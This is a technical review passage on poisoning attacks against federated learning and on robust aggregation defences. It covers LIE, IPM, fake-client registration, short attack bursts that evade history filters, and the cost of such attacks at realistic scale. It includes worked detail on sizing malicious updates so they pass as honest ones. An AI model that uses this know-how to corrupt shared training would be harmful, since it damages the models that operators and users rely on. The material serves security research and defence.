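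The LIE attack had the opposite pattern. On IID CIFAR-10, it reduced plain averaging's accuracy to 10.00% under FedSGD but only to 78.10% under FedAvg. It did almost no harm on MNIST. The way the attack chooses its size explains these results.

For each parameter, the attackers calculate the mean and standard deviation of the honest clients' values. They all send the mean shifted by z standard deviations. Under the usual formula, which Zhang and colleagues give, z is about 0.25 for five attackers among 20 clients. The shifted value looks normal because many honest clients' values are farther from the mean.

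The attack shifts the plain average by βz, or about 0.06 standard deviations. This is hard to notice in one round, because random variation in the mean of the 15 honest values is about four times as large. Over many rounds, the random variation tends to cancel, while the attackers' shifts add up if they are always in the same direction. If the spread stays the same, the accumulated shift exceeds the typical accumulated random variation after about 17 rounds.

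Batch size matters because the attackers' push is proportional to the spread of the honest gradients. Cutting clients' batches to a quarter of their size doubles the standard deviation of their gradients, so the attackers can push twice as hard without standing out. The true gradient stays the same, so the error floor from a constant push would be about four times as high.

Li and colleagues tested this on IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, using batches of 64, 128, 512 and 2,500. Plain averaging became more resistant to LIE as the batches grew, but its accuracy was still unacceptable at 2,500. At that size, every client uses all its data in each step, so there is no sampling noise. The clients' gradients still differ a little because each client has different images, and the attackers can hide within those differences.

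Local training can reduce the relative spread in a similar way. Over 50 steps in roughly the same direction, the useful part of the update grows about 50-fold, but independent noise grows only about sevenfold. Li and colleagues also measured the angles between honest updates and found that, with IID data, FedAvg updates pointed in nearly the same direction, while many pairs of FedSGD gradients pointed in partly opposite directions. This wider spread makes it much easier for an attacker to pass off a malicious gradient as an honest one.

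Later results suggest that LIE, with z set by its formula, does not always make plain averaging collapse on CIFAR-10. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, LIE hardly affected IID CIFAR-10 under FedSGD. Accuracy averaged over all the aggregation rules was 74.4%, compared with 74.7% without an attack. If plain averaging had fallen to 10%, the other rules would have had to average about 78%, higher than without the attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the small z that the formula produces. They also used a different network and a lower learning rate.

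### An attack that lasts only a few passes

All the attacks so far continue throughout training. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tested a short burst, but against a filter rather than plain averaging. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li had designed the filter in an earlier paper for convex losses, which have no poor local minima where training can get stuck. It adds up each client's gradients from the start of training and excludes clients whose totals stray too far from the rest.

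A client that is honest most of the time accumulates little deviation, so it can deviate sharply for a short period and stay within the filter's limit. In the experiment, four of the ten clients sent −5 times their gradients for five consecutive passes over the data and were honest otherwise, and the filter did not catch them.

| When the burst began | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pass 75 or earlier | The parameters became NaN within one pass |
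| Passes 80 to 115, after the first cut in the learning rate | Accuracy fell to 10% within one pass, and training diverged completely within three |
| Passes 120 to 155, after the second cut | Accuracy fell to 11% within two passes and never recovered above 40% |

If the filter excluded nobody, the server took a plain average, with c = 1 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.4, and the model would have moved backwards at 1.4 times its normal speed. But Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that this kind of attack can also make the filter exclude most honest clients, which would be worse than plain averaging. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about FedSGD.

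The formula for c makes the results plausible. For the loss w²/2 with c = −1.4 and a learning rate of 0.1, each round multiplies w by 1.14, so one pass of 500 rounds multiplies it by about 10²⁸. At a learning rate of 0.01, one pass multiplies w by about 1,000, and at 0.001 it only doubles w. Bursts later in training, when the learning rate is lower, should therefore take longer to do damage, as they did in the experiment. The low learning rate also slows recovery once the attackers stop, which may be why accuracy stayed below 40% after the last bursts.

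Under plain averaging, attackers would not need to behave honestly first to gain influence, because the server keeps no record of past behaviour. A client that has just joined has as much influence on the next round as one that has been honest for thousands of rounds.

### High loss with high accuracy

Most of these experiments measure accuracy, whereas the theory describes the loss or its gradient. A high loss does not always mean low accuracy. In one FedSGD run on non-IID MNIST with 15% attackers, Li and colleagues found that the loss had risen to 100,000, the upper limit of their plot, after 4,000 rounds, yet the model still classified 92% of the test images correctly. This run tested their own defence, ClippedClustering, against an attack tailored to it, but the same mismatch can occur with any classifier.

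A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. Accuracy depends only on which class that is, but cross-entropy, the usual training loss, also depends on the margins between the scores. The loss is close to zero when the correct class is far ahead. When a wrong class is far ahead, the loss is roughly equal to that class's lead over the correct one.

Suppose a two-class classifier gets 92 of 100 images right, and the class it picks always scores 5 points higher than the other. The eight errors have a loss of about 5 each and the correct answers almost none, so the average loss is about 0.4. If an attack multiplies all the scores by 1,000, every prediction stays the same and accuracy remains 92%, but the eight errors now have a loss of 5,000 each and the average rises to 400. Multiplying the original scores by 250,000 gives an average loss of 100,000.

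An attack can therefore prevent mathematical convergence without immediately lowering accuracy. For plain averaging, Li and colleagues plot only accuracy, so a result such as 96.98% under LIE on MNIST does not show whether the loss had settled. Whether a failure to converge matters depends on how the model is used. A keyboard that displays the most likely next word only needs to rank the words correctly. A bank that predicts credit risk needs accurate probabilities, and a model with 92% accuracy and a loss of 100,000 is extremely confident even when it is wrong.

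## What do robust aggregation rules change, and when does plain averaging do better?

A robust aggregation rule ignores or shrinks some client updates to limit how far a minority of clients can move the server's update. The server cannot tell which of the ignored or shrunken updates came from honest clients, so robust rules lose accuracy when honest clients' updates differ. Plain averaging does better when that loss exceeds the damage attackers can do.

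### Four rules and one outlier

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each gradient entry across workers. Later papers credit it to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), which looked for rules that lose as little accuracy as any defence can.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, picks one client's whole vector. For an assumed f attackers among n clients, the server adds up the squared distances from each vector to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the vector with the smallest total.

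Norm clipping shortens every vector that exceeds a length limit without changing its direction, then averages all the vectors. In sign voting, or SignSGD, which Bernstein and colleagues analysed, the server moves every parameter by a fixed amount in the direction given by a majority vote on gradient signs.

Suppose six honest clients send −1, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8, which average 4. A seventh client sends −52, which changes the average to −4. The table compares the rules, with Krum set for one attacker and norm clipping set to a limit of 6.

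| Rule | Honest clients only | Attacker sends −52 | Attacker sends −5,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | −4 | −739 |
| Median | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Krum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Norm clipping | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Sign voting | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Krum chooses 6 because it has the lowest score, which is the sum of squared distances to a value's four nearest neighbours. For 6, those distances are 1, 2, 3 and 5, so its score is 39. The value 3 scores 45, and −52 scores nearly 12,000. Multiplying the false value by 100 changes the mean but not the result of any robust rule. However, none of the robust rules returns the honest average of 4, even without the attacker.

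### Large attacks and small ones

Robust rules help most against very large updates. In the experiments by Li and colleagues with five attackers among 20 clients, Krum kept 96.15% accuracy on IID MNIST under IPM with ε = 100, while the mean fell to 10.32%. Sign voting also helped in the load-forecasting study by Husnoo and colleagues. With three data-poisoning clients out of ten, its error rose from 9.7% to 17.3%, compared with 38.9% for plain averaging. (That study's figures have the inconsistencies described earlier, so the size of the gain is uncertain.)

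The advantage depends much more on the attack when the task is harder. The next table gives the accuracy (%) that Li and colleagues reported for FedSGD on IID CIFAR-10. Their own method, ClippedClustering, clips the updates, groups them by direction and averages the larger group.

| Attack by 5 of 20 clients | Mean | Median | Krum | ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.35 | 78.78 | 67.47 | 81.58 |
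| IPM, ε = 0.5 | 81.22 | 44.42 | 58.17 | 80.34 |
| IPM, ε = 100 | 10.00 | 33.31 | 50.60 | 81.32 |
| Sign flipping | 57.62 | 68.76 | 65.24 | 77.94 |
| Label flipping | 75.86 | 59.60 | 67.90 | 79.18 |
| Noise | 10.00 | 10.00 | 60.26 | 73.89 |
| LIE | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

A weak inner-product manipulation (IPM) attack barely affects plain averaging, but it lowers the median's score by 34 points and Krum's by nine, though Krum's score was lower to begin with. Both rules favour values near the middle of the group, and a small false update can be closer to the middle than most honest ones.

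For Krum, this follows from the distances between updates. Two honest gradients with independent noise of variance σ² are a squared distance of about 2σ² apart. An IPM update, −ε times the true gradient g, has almost no noise, so its squared distance from an honest gradient is about σ² + (1 + ε)²‖g‖². The false update is therefore closer whenever σ is more than (1 + ε)‖g‖, which is 1.5‖g‖ for ε = 0.5. Krum then tends to select the false update, and with this ε the model moves backwards at half its normal speed.

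Even one attacker can reduce accuracy under a robust rule. In Li and colleagues' FedAvg runs on IID CIFAR-10, a single weak IPM client among 20 reduced accuracy by 10% under Krum and under two rules based on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). Krum's convergence proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the noise is small relative to the gradient, which becomes harder to satisfy as the gradient shrinks during training.

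The median has a similar weakness. When an entry of the true gradient is much smaller than its noise, about half of the honest values are positive and half negative. If five of the 20 clients send the same false value close to zero, it falls in the middle, and the median equals it about 70% of the time. Under strong IPM, the false values all lie at one end. This moves the median to about a third of the way in from that end of the 15 honest values, or about 0.4 standard deviations in the wrong direction. A stronger attack doesn't increase this shift, but the shift is enough to reverse any entry smaller than 0.4 times its noise.

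Clipping doesn't favour middle values in this way, but it needs a suitable limit on update length. Centred clipping scored 0.79% on IID MNIST under strong IPM, which would be explained by too loose a limit. If clipping leaves each false update ten times as long as the honest average, five attackers among 20 clients still give c = 1 − 0.25 × 11 = −1.75. ClippedClustering instead sets its limit to the median length of all past updates, which a minority of attackers cannot control.

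### Honest clients with unusual data

When clients' data differ, honest updates spread out and the robust rules exclude more of them. The table shows the FedSGD accuracy (%) that Li and colleagues reported with no attackers.

| Rule | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 97.13 | 96.70 | 82.35 | 81.15 |
| Median | 96.07 | 80.10 | 78.78 | 10.00 |
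| Krum | 96.04 | 78.57 | 67.47 | 10.00 |
| ClippedClustering | 97.04 | 95.91 | 81.58 | 76.83 |

On non-IID CIFAR-10, the median and Krum reduced accuracy as much as a successful attack would. FedAvg narrowed their gap with the mean, but the mean still reached 63.35%, compared with 57.62% for the median and 27.09% for Krum.

For example, suppose ten clients each hold images of a different digit and train a softmax regression, a simple classifier that starts by giving every digit a probability of 10%. One of its weights links a particular pixel to the score for "7". This weight's gradient is −0.9 times the pixel's brightness for an image of a 7, and 0.1 times the brightness for any other digit.

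If the pixel has brightness 1 in the 7s and 0.2 in the other digits, one client sends −0.9 and nine send 0.02. The mean is −0.072, so the server raises the weight, as it should. The median is 0.02, so the server lowers it. A sign vote also lowers it, by nine votes to one. Krum selects a single client's vector, so each step trains the model on just one digit.

The client with the 7s has the only examples of that digit, and its update is the outlier. Norm clipping does less harm here because it keeps the direction of every update. If the ten vectors have similar lengths, clipping hardly changes their relative weights.

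Even with IID data, Krum loses the main benefit of averaging, which is noise reduction, because its output is about as noisy as one client's gradient. MultiKrum reduces the noise by averaging several of the best-scoring vectors. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

The trimmed mean scored 80.98% on non-IID CIFAR-10 without attackers, but the experimenters seem to have set it to trim nothing in that case, since its MNIST scores without attackers match the mean's to two decimal places. A server that doesn't know the number of attackers has to trim in every round, so the 80.98% may not show how well the rule handles uneven data in practice. With five weak IPM attackers, the trimmed mean fell to 10.00% on non-IID CIFAR-10, while the mean scored 79.44%.

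Uneven data also makes malicious updates harder to tell apart from honest ones. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* reports that LIE and IPM become much more effective against existing defences once the attacker adjusts them to the wider spread of honest updates. The adjusted attacks often do more damage than Min-Max, an attack designed for such data.

### The cost of protection without attackers

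Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The more attackers a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are no attackers.

Chen and colleagues give the bound in terms of f̂, the number of attackers the rule is designed to withstand. When every client is honest, the squared distance between the rule's output and the true average can be at least f̂/(n − f̂) times the variance of the clients' updates.

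The example behind the f/(n − f) limit on robust rules also explains this bound. If n − f̂ clients send 0 and f̂ clients send 1, the rule has to output 0 because the clients sending 1 could all be attackers. But if everyone is honest, the correct output is f̂/n. The squared error is then (f̂/n)², the variance is (f̂/n)(1 − f̂/n), and their ratio is f̂/(n − f̂).

| Attackers the rule must withstand, out of 20 | Worst-case squared error, as a share of the variance |
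|---|---|
| 0 (plain mean) | 0% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 9 | 82% |

The trimmed mean achieves the lowest possible error for each f̂. The median has no setting for f̂, so its worst-case error with 20 clients is always 82% of the variance. Yang and colleagues also proved tight lower bounds on how fast gradient descent can converge with such rules, and the same trade-off appears in those bounds.

These are worst cases. If clients' data are similar and their batches are large, the variance is small and so is the error, which is consistent with Krum and the median losing one point of accuracy on IID MNIST. An operator who expects few attackers can reduce the error by choosing a small f̂, but the guarantee no longer holds if the true number of attackers exceeds f̂.

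### When attackers can change only labels

Peng and colleagues identify conditions under which no aggregation rule can beat plain averaging by more than a constant factor. The 2024 conference paper by Peng, Li and Ling covers exact gradients, and a longer version adds mini-batch noise and momentum.

The result compares ξ, the most that any honest client's gradient can differ from the honest average, with A, the corresponding limit for poisoned clients. The mean's error floor is β²A². The theorem also assumes that the loss is smooth and bounded below, and that mini-batch noise has bounded variance.

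For a robust rule, the floor is proportional to ξ², because the rule's error comes from disagreement among honest clients. Peng and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a floor below β² min(A², ξ²)/8 if its output doesn't depend on which clients are honest. They construct two cases in which the server receives the same set of updates but the honest clients have different goals, so any single output must be wrong in at least one case.

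If A is no larger than ξ, or larger by at most a constant factor, the mean's floor has the same form as this lower limit, which makes it "order-optimal". For softmax regression, Peng and colleagues show that this happens when each honest client holds one class that no other honest client has and the clients' inputs are of similar size.

However, the constant can be large. With nine honest clients and ten classes, the bounds allow A to be about eight times ξ, which would make the mean's floor about 60 times higher than if A and ξ were equal. In the experiments with one class per client, the two were close.

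The next table shows how each floor grows with the share of poisoned clients, in units of ξ², when A and ξ are of the same order. The FABA rule repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average. The formulas omit constant factors that vary between rules, so the table indicates growth within each column but not which rule is best in a given row.

| Share poisoned (β) | Mean, β² | Centred clipping, β | Trimmed mean, β²/(1 − 2β)² | FABA, β²/(1 − 3β)² |
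|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 9 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.4 | 4 | no guarantee |

With few poisoned clients, the trimmed mean and FABA do about as well as theory allows. The trimmed mean's guarantee breaks down when the fraction of poisoned clients nears one half, and FABA's when it nears one third, while plain averaging's error floor keeps growing as β².

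### Experiments with false labels

Peng and colleagues tested ten clients, one of them poisoned, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The poisoned client either changed each label b to 9 − b or used the label with the lowest probability under the current model. With IID data, the mean was clearly the worst rule for softmax regression but close to the others for neural networks. When each client held data from only one class, the mean did best on every task, although all the rules did much worse than a run without an attack.

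Part of that shortfall was unavoidable. The poisoned client held all the training images of its class, so even a server that excluded it would have had no correct examples of that class. With ten classes, accuracy could not have gone much above 90%.

They also varied how unevenly they divided the data and how many of the poisoned client's labels were false. The table gives accuracy (%) for a two-layer network on MNIST. A smaller Dirichlet parameter means a more uneven split. LFighter is a defence against label flipping that groups similar gradients and discards the groups that look poisoned.

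| Dirichlet parameter | False labels | Mean | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 94.41 | 94.29 | 94.20 |
| 5 | All | 94.15 | 93.71 | 94.37 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.07 | 91.34 | 91.70 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.27 | 80.54 | 94.49 |
| 0.03 | None | 94.26 | 85.23 | 85.17 |
| 0.03 | All | 83.12 | 75.14 | 93.96 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.56 | 80.08 | 86.81 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.05 | 72.58 | 81.62 |

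With no false labels, the mean stays at about 94% however uneven the data, while the trimmed mean loses 14 points. The trimmed mean still dropped the highest and lowest value of each entry, so the loss directly measures how much this defense hurts when there is no attacker.

The mean's advantage under attack is narrower. When all the poisoned client's labels were false, LFighter beat the mean by about 11 points at both 0.1 and 0.03, and the mean led only at 0.01. When 60% of the labels were false, the mean was the best rule at 0.05. The experiments therefore support plain averaging when data are extremely uneven or only some labels are false, but a defence designed for label flipping can do much better when all the labels are false and the data are less uneven.

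Peng and colleagues repeated the neural-network tests with two and three poisoned clients out of ten. All the rules lost accuracy as the number of poisoned clients rose, but the mean still generally did best when each client held data from one class.

### Can poisoned data imitate any update?

The theorem offers no protection against model poisoning, because no finite A covers a client that can send any vector.

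In some models, an attacker can produce any gradient by poisoning data alone. Consider a linear model that predicts a number y from inputs x, with the loss (w·x − y)²/2. The gradient for one example is (w·x − y)x. An attacker who wants to send the vector v can use an example with x = v and y = w·v − 1, and the client's software then correctly computes the gradient v. Because y depends on the parameters w, which change every round, the attacker needs a new example each time.

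Even an attacker who can change only y can make this gradient arbitrarily long, though only in directions that its inputs allow. The limit in Peng and colleagues' example therefore depends on the labels being classes. In softmax regression, a false label can change the error in the predicted probabilities by only a limited amount, so the gradient for one image is never more than twice as long as the image's vector of pixel values. The gradient has no such limit in a forecasting model whose targets are unbounded.

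Results differ on whether Byzantine attacks, in which attackers send arbitrary updates, do more harm than data poisoning. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) cites a 2022 paper by Farhadkhani, Guerraoui, Villemaud and colleagues whose title refers to an equivalence between data poisoning and Byzantine gradient attacks. But *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms More Than Data Poisoning* (2025) finds that, under robust aggregation rules, the best Byzantine attack can harm a model's performance on new data more than the best data poisoning attack can.

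The 2025 paper recommends zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a client prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. If clients had to prove that their inputs were within an allowed range and that they had computed their gradients correctly, an attacker could attack only by poisoning data. Plain averaging would then be much easier to defend, at least for classifiers.

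### The one-half limit and trusted data

Robust rules usually require that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) presents a method that tolerates q attackers as long as the total number of clients is at least slightly more than 2q. This holds even if the attackers know everything about the system and different clients are Byzantine in each round.

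No rule that relies only on the clients' updates can guarantee a good result once half the clients are Byzantine. The server then needs other evidence to tell which half is honest.

A trusted dataset can provide that evidence. In FLTrust, a method that Xiao and colleagues use for comparison, the server keeps a small set of checked examples and trains on them each round to produce a reference update r. It rescales every client's update to the length of r and weights it by the cosine of the angle between the update and r, giving zero weight if the cosine is negative. A sign-flipping attacker therefore usually gets zero weight, but so does an honest client whose unusual data make the cosine negative.

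BR-DRAG, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, turns such updates towards r instead of discarding them. Let x be the cosine of the angle between a client's update g and r. The server replaces g with

v = (1 − λ)(‖r‖/‖g‖)g + λr, where λ = k(1 − x)

and k is a setting that Xiao and colleagues fix at 0.5 in their experiments. An exactly opposite update has x = −1 and λ = 1, so the server replaces it with r itself.

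With k = 0.5, the formula for v implies that the part of v along r is (1 + x²)/2 times the length of r. This is at least half the length of r whatever the client sends, so the model moves forward along r even in a round where every client is malicious. Each attacker can still push sideways by up to about 0.65 times the length of r. The guaranteed forward movement helps explain why training still converged with 60% attackers.

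The protection depends on the root dataset, which contained 3,000 examples by default. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they made it smaller, corrupted up to 10% of it, or removed three classes. With 5% of its root data corrupted, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean data. The researchers did not compare BR-DRAG with training on the root dataset alone, so the experiments do not show how much the honest clients' data contributed when most clients were malicious.

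## How exposed are real systems that average updates?

In most of the experiments described so far, between 10% and 40% of the clients were malicious. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers have tested plain averaging under conditions that a large operator is unlikely to meet.

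### Realistic attacker shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish cross-device systems from cross-silo systems. In a cross-device system, the clients are phones or similar devices, and the server picks a small fraction of them each round. In a cross-silo system, the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

| Setting | Realistic range | Range in earlier studies of untargeted attacks |
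|---|---|---|
| Total clients, cross-device | 1,000 to 10 billion | 50 to 100 |
| Total clients, cross-silo | 2 to 100 | 50 to 100 |
| Clients per round | Small fraction (cross-device), all (cross-silo) | All |
| Compromised share, data poisoning | Up to 0.1% | 20% to 50% |
| Compromised share, model poisoning | Up to 0.01% | 20% to 50% |

The realistic ranges come from surveys and discussions among practitioners, so they are informed judgments rather than measured infection rates. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs such a system.

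Controlling even 0.01% of a billion phones would take 100,000 devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate a cost of $25 for each phone the attacker buys and modifies, or $2.5 million in total. The attacker would also have to avoid malware detection and keep up with changes to the training software. They also point out that a team with these skills could use the same access to steal passwords or commit bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach more than 10% of clients, but would probably also control the server and have no need to poison updates.

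They consider model poisoning impractical in cross-silo systems, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They therefore tested only data poisoning there, and found that it had no effect on plain averaging. This argument is about motive and access, so it is less reassuring about bugs. In a group of ten hospitals, a faulty client takes part in every round and has a tenth of the weight.

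### Damage at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated cross-device systems on three tasks, CIFAR-10, Purchase and FEMNIST (a set of handwritten characters). Clients made several training passes over their data before replying, so the algorithm was FedAvg. The table gives the accuracy (%) of plain averaging, as reported in the paper's introduction.

| Task | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
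|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The results section of the same paper gives FEMNIST losses of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning, instead of 2 and 10. The attacker share of 0.01% is also puzzling, because it is about three clients on FEMNIST but only a tenth of a client on CIFAR-10 and half a client on Purchase. The CIFAR-10 and Purchase results therefore cannot come from a fixed group of attackers of the stated size.

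A larger problem is that the paper measures damage by the highest accuracy a model reaches during training. Against plain averaging, its model poisoners multiply their updates by a factor such as 10²⁰, and Shejwalkar and colleagues write that one such update completely poisons the model. The highest accuracy therefore mostly reflects how far training got before the server first picked an attacker.

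On FEMNIST, the server picked 50 clients per round for 500 rounds. With three attackers among 34,000 clients, it would pick an attacker about once every 227 rounds, and at least once in about 89% of runs. In most runs, the final model would probably be useless even if the recorded accuracy was high. Recorded accuracy is a reasonable measure for an operator that keeps earlier models and has reliable test data, because it can go back to the best model, but not for an operator that releases the last round's model.

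Simple defences did well by the same measure. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack with a realistic share of attackers lowered accuracy by more than about one point on any task. Even with 1% of clients compromised, the drop stayed below one point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% attackers. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy with norm clipping fell by less than 5%.

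Norm clipping also takes little computation, since the server computes each update's norm only once. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs when 5,000 clients take part in a round.

Limiting how much data each client can use helps against data poisoning. The poisoners in the table each trained on 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while an honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. When poisoners could use no more than 1,000 times the honest average, poisoners making up as much as 1% of clients did negligible damage on these two tasks, even with plain averaging.

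### Fake clients

*MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) argues that an attacker can register fake clients, since free emulators let one computer imitate many Android devices. The attacker may therefore not need to take over anyone's phone.

A fake client has no genuine data and sees only the models the server broadcasts. In Cao and Gong's attack, it picks a useless model w′, for example one with random parameters, and sends λ(w′ − w(t)) in every round, with λ set to a million. The server multiplies the average update by its learning rate and adds the result to the model.

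In the MNIST experiment, the learning rate was 0.01. With 1,000 genuine and 10 fake clients, the false updates add 0.01 × (10/1,010) × 10⁶ ≈ 99 times the vector from w(t) to w′. Ignoring the honest clients' contribution, the model overshoots w′ and ends up 98 times as far from it as before, and the distance grows by the same factor in the next round. With λ = 10,100 instead of 10⁶, the model would land exactly on w′.

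Those 10 fake clients, 1% of the number of genuine ones, reduced plain averaging to random guessing on all three tasks, as did fake clients that sent large random numbers. With 10% fake clients, the trimmed mean lost 32% of accuracy on Purchase. Even with norm clipping added, the trimmed mean reached at most 68% accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, at any clipping limit, compared with 85% without an attack.

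These results don't contradict the production study's measurements, because they concern attacker shares at least 100 times larger than the study's limit for model poisoning. The disagreement is about who can join. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator blocks fake accounts, and say that an operator who can't should fix that before using federated learning.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, argue that each position is right for some systems. (Houmansadr also co-wrote the production study.) They argue that Gboard and Siri are well protected against mass registration, but applications built on third-party software may not be. They also test a mixed attack, in which the attacker takes over a few real clients and uses their data to generate realistic data for many fake ones.

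The next table shows their results for norm clipping on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients. Accuracy is again the highest the model reached. The costs are based on an assumed price of $1 per hijacked device and the assumption that only 1% of such devices run the target application.

| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.52 |
| 1 real and 110 fake | $111 | 49.46 |
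| 5 real and 106 fake | $500 | 44.79 |
| 100 real | $10,000 | 41.73 |

The fake clients do most of the damage at about 1% of the cost. Norm clipping, which worked almost perfectly in the production study, isn't enough once 10% of clients are malicious. Mozaffari and colleagues left plain averaging out of their tests because a single malicious client can reduce the model to nearly random guessing.

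Later attacks need even less information or coordination. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) reports that fake clients can defeat eight defences without knowing anything about the genuine clients. They keep their updates consistent from round to round so that the effects don't cancel. *XFED* points out that client verification may expose fake clients, and proposes spreading its uncoordinated attack through malware instead. It puts the share of attackers needed for a successful attack at about 20%, but that figure comes from work on robust aggregation rules, not plain averaging.

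### When the server picks a few clients per round

In the earlier example of random selection, 10 of 100 clients were malicious and the server picked 10 each round. The chance of picking only honest clients is (90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91), or 33%, so about 67% of rounds include at least one attacker. The table shows how the progress factor c varies between rounds at three attack strengths.

| Attackers picked | Share of rounds | c at ε = 1 | c at ε = 4 | c at ε = 19 |
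|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.6 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.4 | −0.5 | −5 |
| 4 or more | 0.8% | 0.2 or less | −1 or less | −7 or less |

The average values of c are 0.8, 0.5 and −1, the same as if all 100 clients took part. Random selection therefore doesn't weaken this kind of attack on average, but it makes progress uneven. At ε = 4, most rounds move the model forward, one in five leaves it where it was, and about 6% move it backwards.

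Against plain averaging, an attacker who sends a very large update needs to be selected only once. If the server selects ten of 100 clients each round, a single attacker has a 99% chance of being selected within 44 rounds. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate that an attacker who wants at least four of the ten places in a round, with 99% probability, must control 71 of the 100 clients. They use this to show how unrealistic many attack studies are, but an attacker needs several places only if the server has some defence.

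The expected number of malicious updates over a training run is the number of clients per round, times the number of rounds, times the share of clients that are compromised. If the server picks 100 clients per round for 1,000 rounds and 0.01% of all clients are compromised, the expected number is ten. The chance of receiving none is about 1 in 22,000, even though about 99% of rounds would be free of attackers.

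The harm from one malicious update depends on its size and timing. For the loss w²/2 with a learning rate of 0.1, 22 honest rounds undo 90% of the damage. If the attacker multiplies its update by 10²⁰, reducing the error to the same level takes about 440 more rounds. A neural network would probably not recover from an update that large, because its calculations would overflow.

Cao and Gong object to the claim that plain averaging is robust in production. They argue that even moderate damage near the end of training may be permanent, because too few honest rounds are left to repair it. Since security is about the worst case, they count even an unlikely draw of attackers late in training against the method.

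Shejwalkar and colleagues found that picking more clients per round made model poisoning of a plain average more effective, because more rounds then included an attacker. The number of clients made no noticeable difference to the robust rules in their tests.

Robust rules can fail when the server picks too few clients per round, because attackers may by chance form a majority of those picked. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, first consider a server that picks one client per round. Training can then converge only if the server never picks an attacker, which has a 0.7% chance over 500 rounds if 1% of clients are attackers. In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, a robust version of FedAvg failed when the server picked fewer than 30 clients per round. For 15 Byzantine clients and 500 rounds, their theory guarantees convergence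 with 99% probability only if the server picks at least 26 clients per round.

Data and Diggavi, in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, take a stricter view and state their guarantee in terms of the attackers' share of the clients picked. Suppose a rule can withstand 25 attackers among 100 clients picked from 1,000. For the rule to be safe in every possible draw, the 1,000 clients can include at most 25 attackers, or 2.5%. Data and Diggavi add that, in practice, the server is unlikely to pick every attacker in every round.

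### When the server cannot see individual updates

An update can reveal details of the data it was computed from. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the updates themselves. In a common design, pairs of clients agree on secret random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold 3 and 5 and agree on 40, they send 43 and −35. Neither number reveals the client's update on its own, but they still add up to 8.

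Plain averaging works unchanged because it needs only the sum. But as on the shared radio channel described earlier, the server can't apply the median, Krum or ordinary norm clipping in the usual way. It also can't tell which client caused a problem.

Checking the size of the sum is a poor substitute for checking each client's update. If nine honest clients each send 1 and an attacker sends −19, the server sees only the total of −10, which is the same size as the 10 it would have seen without the attack. The server could instead compare the sum's direction with a gradient from trusted data, but if the sum fails this check, the server has to discard the whole round. With 10 attackers among 100 clients and 10 clients picked per round, attackers could force it to discard about two-thirds of its rounds.

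Some limits on size are still possible:

- The client's own software can clip the update before hiding it. This stops data poisoners and many accidental faults, but not an attacker who has replaced the software.
- These protocols usually add whole numbers within a fixed range that wraps around like a clock. If the range is only just wide enough for n updates with entries of at most C, no entry of the average can exceed C. That rules out a factor of 10²⁰, but one client can still move the average anywhere within the limit.
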